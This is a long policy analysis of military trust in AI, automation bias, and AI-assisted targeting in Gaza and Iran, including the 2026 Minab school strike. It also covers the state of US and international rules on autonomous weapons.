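Research on serving officers has mostly examined what they say they would trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw their generals and admirals. Nearly 100 officers each rated nine imaginary AI systems for use in a large war. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust averaged 0.68 when a human shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 for systems that killed the most civilians. International regulation raised trust, while an adversary's use of the same technology made no difference. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

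These preferences are sensible, and senior British officers weighed similar things in a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues that Lushenko cites. Younger people may be less demanding. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko describes giving the survey to nearly 500 trainee officers at American universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. This seems to conflict with the caution of the West Point cadets, but they were identifying aircraft, which is a very different task from rating an imaginary weapon.

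Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may endorse weapons they do not trust. In a podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he attributed this to senior leaders' insistence that AI is needed to stay ahead of an enemy. Similarly, students in Skitka's laboratory underrated the aid and obeyed it anyway. If people can distrust a system and still go along with it, surveys of trust are a poor guide to what they will do when they use it.

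Lushenko also said in the podcast that cadets can be trained to trust "minotaur" warfare, in which an AI directs and humans carry out its decisions. He was drawing on *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), an article he wrote with Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who argued that killer robots leave nobody responsible. Another guest, the philosopher Adam Henschke, pointed out that whether people trust a machine is a separate question from whether it deserves their trust. A course could easily change how much cadets trust a machine without anyone having looked into whether it deserves that trust.

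### What training can and cannot teach

Skitka's experiment is still the best evidence that training helps, because it assigned the lesson at random. It supports teaching people how machines mislead them but gives little support to ordering them to check the advice. The West Point result is consistent with this but could have other causes. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason to be wary of short introductory courses, which might move officers from ignorance to the middle of the curve, where people are overconfident. But they compared different people at one time rather than following anyone through a course, so their study does not show that courses have this effect.

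All these experiments test a fairly narrow skill, the ability to judge when to believe an adviser on a question of fact, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or a gauge is in the red. Officers need this skill, but no participant had to decide how many civilian deaths a target was worth, and mistakes had no consequences. A course that halved how often officers followed bad advice would not improve the stricter or the looser officer's judgement of *H*, the harm of a mistaken strike.

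The experiments also do not show whether AI advice widened the gap in results between cadets and the public, as we would expect if machines make good judgement more valuable. Kahn and colleagues report how often bad advice misled each group, but the cadets were already much better at the task while practising, before they received any advice.

### Why people may check a better machine less

Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking an accurate machine less is partly a sensible use of time. Suppose each check takes ten minutes. If the software is wrong once in ten recommendations, a checker who never misses anything will find an error about every 100 minutes. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the same checker will work for about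 a month between errors and get hardly any of the practice that Bainbridge thought operators need.

Fewer mistakes can get through even when people check a machine's advice less carefully, provided the advice becomes accurate enough. Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations and is right 90% of the time, and that staff catch 60 of the 100 errors, so 40 get through. An update then raises the accuracy to 99%, and the staff relax and catch only one of the ten errors, so nine get through. BrainFacts describes a medical study with a similar result. AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%, and automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes.

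Accuracy might drop back to 90% if the enemy builds dummy depots or the force moves to a country where the software has never been used. Staff who have got used to catching only one error in ten would then let 90 errors through, more than twice as many as with the old software. The figures behind everybody's confidence would still look excellent, because they came from before the change.

One possible remedy is to plant some errors, as the experimenters did. Airport security systems show screeners X-ray images of imaginary weapons for this reason. If one recommendation in 50 were a planted fake, checkers would get regular practice, and their superiors would learn how many errors they catch. A headquarters that tried this would need a very reliable way of removing the fakes before anyone sent an aircraft.

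## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In a real war, no one knows in advance where the errors are, and an officer who misses one may not learn of it for weeks, if ever. Most public information about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran comes from insiders who spoke to journalists anonymously. They describe decisions with real consequences, but some may be defending a colleague, a programme or themselves.

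### What Gospel and Lavender produced

The Israeli military has used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures for attack in Gaza, and another called Lavender to rate people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the fighting in 2021, he said, the machine produced 100 in a single day, and the military attacked half of them.

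Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. They said the Lavender system learned from surveillance data what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common, then scored most people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's score. At one point the list of suspects reached 37,000 names. Another tool alerted officers when men on the list entered their family homes, where the military often bombed them.

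### Three accounts of who decided

According to Abraham's sources, staff checked a few hundred of Lavender's names early in the war and found that about 90% were right. Commanders then let officers treat the list almost as an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. At that pace, 26 people could get through all 37,000 names in an eight-hour shift. If a tenth of the names were wrong, they would have passed about 3,700 people who were not militants. (The list was of suspects, and the military did not attack everyone on it.)

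In this account, the officer at the desk exercised almost no judgement, but other people decided that 90% accuracy was good enough and how broadly to define a militant. When the definition widened, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. The sources said that commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and sometimes more than 100 for a senior one. Each of these decisions covered thousands of cases, much as the officer's single setting of *H*, the harm of a mistaken strike, covers a whole list.

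The Israeli military denied most of this. It said that it had no AI system that identified militants or predicted whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition. If so, an analyst made the judgement in each case.

The denial and the officers' accounts could both be partly accurate, because the denial concerns what the rules required and the officers describe what they did in particular weeks. Records of how long each check lasted and how many names the analysts rejected would do much to resolve the disagreement, but outsiders have not seen them.

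The Washington Post's December 2024 investigation, *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war*, drew attention to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. It described Lavender's output as a percentage, and reported a dispute inside the military over the quality of the intelligence the machine produced and whether people were scrutinising it enough. The military told the Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The Post's account implies that whoever chose the percentage threshold made the main judgement. This fits Abraham's reporting fairly well, and it could also fit the military's denial if analysts did examine every name above the threshold.

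A target list's average accuracy can hide the higher risk of error a commander has accepted for some of the names. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30,000 names on a list are each 95% likely to belong to militants and the other 7,000 are each 70% likely. A random sample would show that the list is right about 90% of the time, but a commander who accepts the whole list on that basis has accepted 70% for the last 7,000 names. By the same arithmetic as in the warehouse example, a 90% threshold treats a mistake as nine times as bad as a success is good, while a 70% threshold treats it as a little over twice as bad. Neither ratio includes harm to the target's family.

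If Abraham's sources are right, what happened in Gaza supports the claim that judgement becomes more valuable, because a poorly chosen threshold would have affected thousands of people. It also suggests that fewer people exercised judgement. But six officers' accounts cannot show what was normal across an army, and nobody has published a comparison with how carefully analysts checked targets before Lavender.

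### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said the operation was nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" assault on Iraq.

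According to a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the 13,000 targets in 38 days included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 connected with industry. The White House claimed that all 13,000 were legitimate, but The New York Times and others reported damage to civilian sites.

Centcom used the Maven Smart System throughout, and Maven now includes Claude, Anthropic's language model. Defense One objected to a Pentagon programmer's description of a "Claude-based system", since Claude is one component of a much larger platform. Accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to find points of interest for intelligence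 officers. These two accounts may differ partly over what counts as suggesting a target. If software moves a site to the top of an old list, that could be described as either proposing a target or only sorting the list.

Cooper has said that people made the final decisions on what to strike and when, but it is less clear how many people were involved. Chad Wahlquist, Maven's chief architect at Palantir, repeated the doubtful comparison of 20 people with 2,000 in an interview quoted in Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, but that comparison is weak evidence of staffing levels in this war.

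### How a school stayed on the target list

On the first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives two other counts: 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Amnesty International, and 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Iranian state media.

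The fullest account of the mistake is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), written by Bloomberg reporters and published in the Los Angeles Times. Officials directly involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation described to them a series of small, preventable failures.

The first was an outdated label in US databases, which listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. The label was once correct, since the school and the base were part of one compound in 2013. Satellite pictures in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), from a Washington Post analysis, show that the school had been walled off since 2015 and had its own entrances by early 2016. Bloomberg dates the end of the building work to 2017. A 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the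 ground. The Inquirer adds that the school may still have had ties to the Guards' navy. Such ties would not have made it a lawful target, though they might have made the old label seem more plausible to someone in a hurry.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and noted them in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the main database from which the military draws its targets. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, according to The Decoder, but nobody updated the record.

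The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials were also using seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* repeated the report. Images that old would date from about 2019, but the wall and the playground were already there by then. Either the images were older than reported, or they were of poor quality, or someone mistook the school for a naval base because it was recorded as one.

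### The last days before the strike

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, says diplomatic talks had just collapsed and staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets. The Guards' naval division was high on Centcom's list. The Minab site still had its old label when it was entered into Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven also cut the time needed to prepare proposed target lists, including assessing how each target served the operation's aims, from hours to several minutes.

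*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts marking records that needed to be rechecked. Three people familiar with the decisions said that senior commanders set the alerts aside, and two of them gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Straight Arrow News. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had begun updating it, starting with mobile and more threatening targets, but had not reached every fixed site before the war started.

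Checking missile launchers before buildings is easy to defend, because a launcher can move overnight. But a building's use can change, and a fixed site at the bottom of the queue can go unchecked for a decade.

Officials cited by Bloomberg described a different problem with the software, saying that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. This seems to conflict with CNN's account, in which the alerts existed and commanders overrode them. Both could be true if the alerts were in the databases but did not carry over into Maven with each record. A reviewer who saw no warning in Maven could then have assumed the record was sound. None of the reporting establishes that this happened, but it would be the same type of mistake that the students made in Skitka's simulator when the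 aid failed to announce an event.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders also reviewed the site. Confidence in the label stayed high at every stage, according to The New Indian Express. If each reviewer began from the same record, their agreement was little better evidence than one person's opinion.

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and Centcom had left the team out of planning. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials were unsure whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

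### Whether the mistake needed AI

In March, US officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably a common human one. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes the case in more detail. Its sources, including former military leaders, say the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The compound in Minab would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance, and probably came from a list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers review. People would have checked it again in the day or two before the strike, and would have taken it off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

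The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports this view, since officials with days to spare and no AI also relied on databases that nobody had updated. Poor image recognition is also unlikely to explain the error in Minab, because the label came from a record that people had made. In 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions, but those figures are old and hardly matter in this case.

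The error could have happened without AI, but AI may have made it more likely. Some people apparently stopped looking for stale records because they thought a machine was doing it. Maven also helped Centcom act on far more records in a day, although it did not make any single record less accurate. Suppose that one old record in 1,000 fails to show that its target is a school. A force that strikes 100 targets from those records has about a one-in-ten chance of hitting a school, while a force that strikes 1,000 should expect to hit one.

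A slower force striking 100 targets instead of 1,000 would have had ten times as long to check each one with the same staff. It might still have hit this building, because the Guards' navy was a priority and the compound could well have been on the shorter list. Without the full investigation, it is impossible to say how much of the haste came from the software and how much from the order to strike so many targets so soon. An administration that wanted 1,000 strikes on the first day might have demanded them without Maven and accepted even less thorough checks.

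Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contract promises. On the public evidence, Palantir's reply seems fair, but it does not address who should have told Centcom's staff what Maven did not check. Some Palantir employees work inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, and they could have told them.

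Palantir, Centcom and the Pentagon's Maven office have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven now re-examines the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Centcom also uses more public information about civilian activity and has tightened its checks on planned targets. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies.

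This makes it harder to argue that nobody could have built such a check before the war. It also gives staff more reason to expect warnings from Maven, so they may give even less attention to a stale record that the new features miss. Maven still cannot correct the main databases by itself, so if it flags a school and nobody changes the record, the next person who looks will find the old label.

### Where a better decision would have been enough

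The analyst judged the site correctly in 2019, seven years before the strike, but the note made no difference because it went into the wrong system. A well-run institution would have transferred it to the right one, perhaps with fairly simple software. This was the earliest chance to change the outcome, though nobody in 2019 could have known that this note would matter more than thousands of others.

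By late February 2026 there was a list of targets, so people knew which records might matter. If CNN's sources are right, commanders also knew that some of the records were out of date. No one has published how many carried an alert. If, for example, 400 of the 1,000 did, and an analyst needed half an hour to compare each record with a recent picture, checking them all would take 200 hours, or one 12-hour day for 17 analysts. Commanders could also have struck the other 600 first. In Minab the evidence was public, since a play area was visible on Google Earth.

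The plan depended on hitting Iran before it could respond, and a commander might reasonably have feared that a day's delay would lead to American deaths. That is a stronger reason to rush a strike on a missile launcher than on a building that had stood in the same place for years. Laurie Blank, a law professor who advised the Pentagon's general counsel from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to justify for targets chosen in advance, especially in an operation launched by choice.

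The alerts were therefore probably the best chance to prevent the strike. The lawyers and commanders could have refused it later, but the record they read gave them no reason to, and the crews who launched the missiles were in an even worse position to refuse. Adding people at the end of the process would have helped only if at least one of them had checked a recent image. Civilian-harm staff might have done this, since their work includes mapping where civilians live, study and play.

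None of this took unusual wisdom, because no one would have approved the strike if they had known the building was a school. The commanders had to decide which errors were tolerable. By setting the alerts aside, they decided, whether or not they thought of it this way, to accept hitting a few wrong buildings for the sake of speed. This is judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. The decision governed hundreds of targets, so it was very important to get right, but it seems to have received little thought.

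### Whether it was a crime

A mistake can be unlawful without being deliberate. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the investigation's reported findings showed that the strike had broken the laws of war and was more than a "blameless mistake". Lawfare argued that failing to keep no-strike lists up to date could break the law, and that individuals who acted recklessly enough could be guilty of a war crime. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argues that the law of armed conflict requires the United States to learn from the strike and reform its procedures.

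In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and Lamerd. The Lamerd strike, on the same day as the one in Minab, scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. The mission said the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school in Minab was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". According to the Hindustan Times, the mission's report is not binding but could help a future case in an international court.

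The alerts also matter here because a commander who knew that a record was years out of date, could check it and struck anyway would be close to recklessness, unlike the careful commander in the warehouse example. CNN's sources said that commanders approved some strikes despite warnings, but they did not say publicly who approved this one or what that person saw. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and a finding against a state does not identify a guilty person.

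### Nine months without a published report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. By 11 March, The New York Times had learned of a preliminary finding. The next day, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part Maven had played in choosing the target, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly because of the investigation.

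The government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. Cooper told Congress that the deaths "correlated" with a US attack and promised transparency. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and a senior administration official said only that the United States does not target civilians.

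After a notable strike, analysts normally review all the imagery and other intelligence internally to work out what happened. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, that review had not begun by early July. In the separate investigation that the Pentagon announced in March, investigators interviewed people involved in the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a public demand for its results on 13 July. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

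In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, but had not settled on a date, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The investigation was officially still under way. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth about civilian deaths in Iran. Mark Esper, defence secretary in Trump's first term, said the United States should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

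The elections passed without the report appearing. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian article that draws on The Atlantic, noted that the Pentagon had still not given the reasons for the strike. The Pentagon had also held no press conferences since early May and was refusing to let some members of Congress visit bases in the region. By early December there was no public record of anyone losing a post or being reprimanded over Minab.

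The House's draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. Negotiators were still working on the bill on 2 December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days begin only when the report is complete, and the Pentagon can keep saying that it isn't. The change of control in Congress may matter more than the bill. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the defence committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

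The Pentagon has moved faster on another failure from the same weekend. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. In mid-November a general briefed at least three of their families on the Army's findings, in one case for about three hours, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Relatives were able to ask questions about the report, although the Army had not published it either and several of them were frustrated that it held nobody to account.

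## What military doctrine and international rules now require

Fully complying with the main American rule on human judgement in weapons would probably not have saved the school in Minab. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs how the Pentagon designs, tests and uses weapons with some autonomy. It covers only weapons, and Maven appears not to be one. The text that governments have been negotiating at the United Nations has much the same gap. Where these rules apply, they mostly require people to use their judgement when they design, approve and plan the use of a weapon, rather than at the moment it strikes.

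### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The original aimed to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must "allow" the people who command and operate it to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

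The word "allow" means this rule governs what a weapon makes possible, so a weapon can satisfy it even if the officer who launches it gives the attack no thought. A separate clause requires that officer to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. The directive does not define "appropriate" or contain the phrase "human in the loop". Requiring a person to start each attack would ban autonomous weapons altogether. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

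Suppose an army wants a drone that hunts rocket launchers for two hours over a valley. Under the directive, the drone must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions. A trained operator must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions off, and the army must certify that its operators have the necessary training. A commander who knows how the drone behaves exercises judgement by accepting two hours over an empty valley but refusing two hours over a town, even without seeing a launcher. Goldfarb and Lindsay would count this as judgement, but Wood and Rebera would not, because nobody would be watching when people with empty bags started to queue beside one of the vehicles.

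Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Two of the three are always the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Before a weapon enters service, the officials must confirm that it has passed realistic tests against a resourceful enemy, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that somebody will watch for changes in its surroundings or data. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or environment requires new reviews. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that the 2012 version of the policy required reviews without explaining how to get one, and that the revision explained the process.

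Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, though not from testing. These include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is understandable because such attacks leave people the least time to decide. But Patriot in automatic mode seems to qualify for it, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

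The directive contains something close to the "tolerance level" that Simpson and Müller want. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. The directive gives no number, and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum standards of risk and reliability. Outsiders cannot check what those standards are in practice. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so the public does not know how many weapons the reviewers have rejected.

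### Why targeting software falls outside

The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but the set of all tanks of a particular model does not. The weapon's software may find and identify possible targets, rank them and choose when to fire, provided the operator decides which to attack. These weapons need no senior review.

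This definition depends on who selects the target, not on how much that person knows. When an agent names the truck that may be carrying a hostage, the officer who approves its choice has "selected" the truck without having seen the agent's search. If the agent runs on a headquarters computer instead of in the weapon, the directive probably does not apply to it. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI do apply, along with targeting doctrine and the law of war. The principles say staff must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they use, but do not require three senior officials to examine a targeting tool before it is used.

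One reason for the gap is that full senior reviews of every change to a platform like Maven would halt the work, since it also handles maps, supplies and schedules, and companies update it constantly. A narrower rule could cover only software that proposes targets or estimates civilian deaths. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, pressed the Pentagon in this direction in a letter of 12 June. He asked how a revised directive would prevent attacks on US troops caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, and which civilian-harm staff were responsible for the risks of such software.

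### The changes of 2026

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April covers this software, because it sets out the whole process of choosing targets. Bloomberg News reviewed the unpublished document and found a new chapter on the future. It describes current systems as having a human in the loop, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and enemies' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

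The same document warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The planned change to machines that start actions by themselves could increase the over-reliance that the doctrine warns against, because monitoring such machines is the job for which Bainbridge thought people were worst suited.

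Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, which describes full autonomy as a future possibility. But the official did not define "critical operational decisions". If the term covers only the final approval of a strike, the statement could be true even if software had selected the buildings an officer saw and the evidence shown with them. The official may also not have counted the older software behind Patriot's automatic mode as AI.

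President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered faster adoption of AI and gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The new version must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the Pentagon must review it every year. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a person on the loop could do. Its section on accountability holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention mistaken strikes.

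The memorandum also cancelled a Biden-era predecessor and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained people responsible for the estimates. This restriction was one of the few American rules aimed directly at decision support in targeting. Trump ordered a replacement policy for AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, but did not require it to keep the restriction.

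Gallego feared that a rushed update would weaken safeguards. He argued in his letter that enemies could exploit hastily fielded weapons by tricking them into killing friendly troops or local civilians, in the hope that the host country would expel US forces. This military argument for careful reviews may persuade officers who think reviews delay readiness.

The Pentagon did not publish the new version of the directive by the deadline. It had still not done so in late September, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo that draws on The Washington Post, and it does not seem to have announced a release by early December. It may have finished the new version and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Either way, outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, has changed, and the 2023 text remains the latest public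 version. The Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027.

Congress may put part of the policy into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, provisions in the annual defence bill would require human judgement without defining it. They would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing. The reporting duty may be more useful than the general principle, because it would let people outside the Pentagon see whether the reviews work.

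The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude model is part of Maven, is about whether a supplier may set its own limits on how its product is used. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered a policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, because it considered the technology too unreliable for such weapons. AP reported that Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude, that Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and that Anthropic sued. The Pentagon can argue that elected leaders and commanders answer for the use of force and need tools that no company can withdraw during an operation. A developer, however, may know best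 where its product fails, and Anthropic can argue that a company may decline to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe. The June memorandum adopts the Pentagon's position and orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system on which troops depend.

### Britain, NATO, China and the 2023 declaration

Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand. British governments have also said that they do not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible only if a weapon that chooses its own targets within human limits does not count as fully autonomous, though it would count as autonomous under the American definition.

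NATO's 2021 principles apply to all the alliance's uses of AI, including decision support. They require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, but leave each member to decide what that means for a particular system.

China has called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described these as lethal weapons that operate without human control at any stage, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all these features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing an armed force would want to buy. China considers other autonomous weapons acceptable if they stay under human control and obey the law of war.

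The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Endorsing states promise to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to train people to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias, and to keep military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". These are sensible measures against failures like those at Minab, where staff seem to have misunderstood what Maven checked. But the declaration is not binding, and no inspectors check whether states comply with it.

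Agreement has since become harder. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes an effort by REAIM, a series of international summits on military AI, to build human responsibility into systems from design and testing to use. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the United States and China declined to sign this year's declaration. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each government might prefer that everyone accept limits, but fears restraining its own forces while an enemy does not.

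### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 working on a set of rules, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

The draft of November 2024 would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) no longer included this prohibition. It described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as "needed" to ensure that a weapon's use complied with international law, and listed measures through which states "should" provide it.

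Those measures are more concrete than the phrase. The draft says that a human should assess the legal obligations, and that commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. This restriction would remove much of the responsibility gap that Matthias described. In firmer language, the draft bans the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also obliges states to ensure individual accountability and to investigate incidents. The draft would not have covered Lavender or Maven, because it applies only to weapons that identify, select and engage targets without a human operator's intervention.

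The experts agreed on a final version on 4 September 2026, after a late round of cuts. Segye Ilbo, again citing The Washington Post, reported that American and Russian diplomats had reworked the text in a closed session lasting about 15 hours. Anonymous sources said that each country brought about ten legal experts and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The deleted provisions reportedly included a requirement that weapons operate predictably and reliably, a duty to consider ethics, and human review before an attack on a target chosen by AI. The Post noted that some of them resembled parts of Directive 3000.09. The United States apparently objects less to these safeguards than to being held to them by an international text.

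The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the agreement "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the rest as the basis for a treaty. Russia accepted that human control was important and said each state should decide how to exercise it. China supported further rules by consensus. Britain wanted a new mandate with broad support but did not call for a binding treaty.

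According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the final text's references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. The chair also used the phrase "control and human judgment". If this is the agreed wording, the new word order may matter, because "human" now describes only the judgement and a government could argue that software provided the control.

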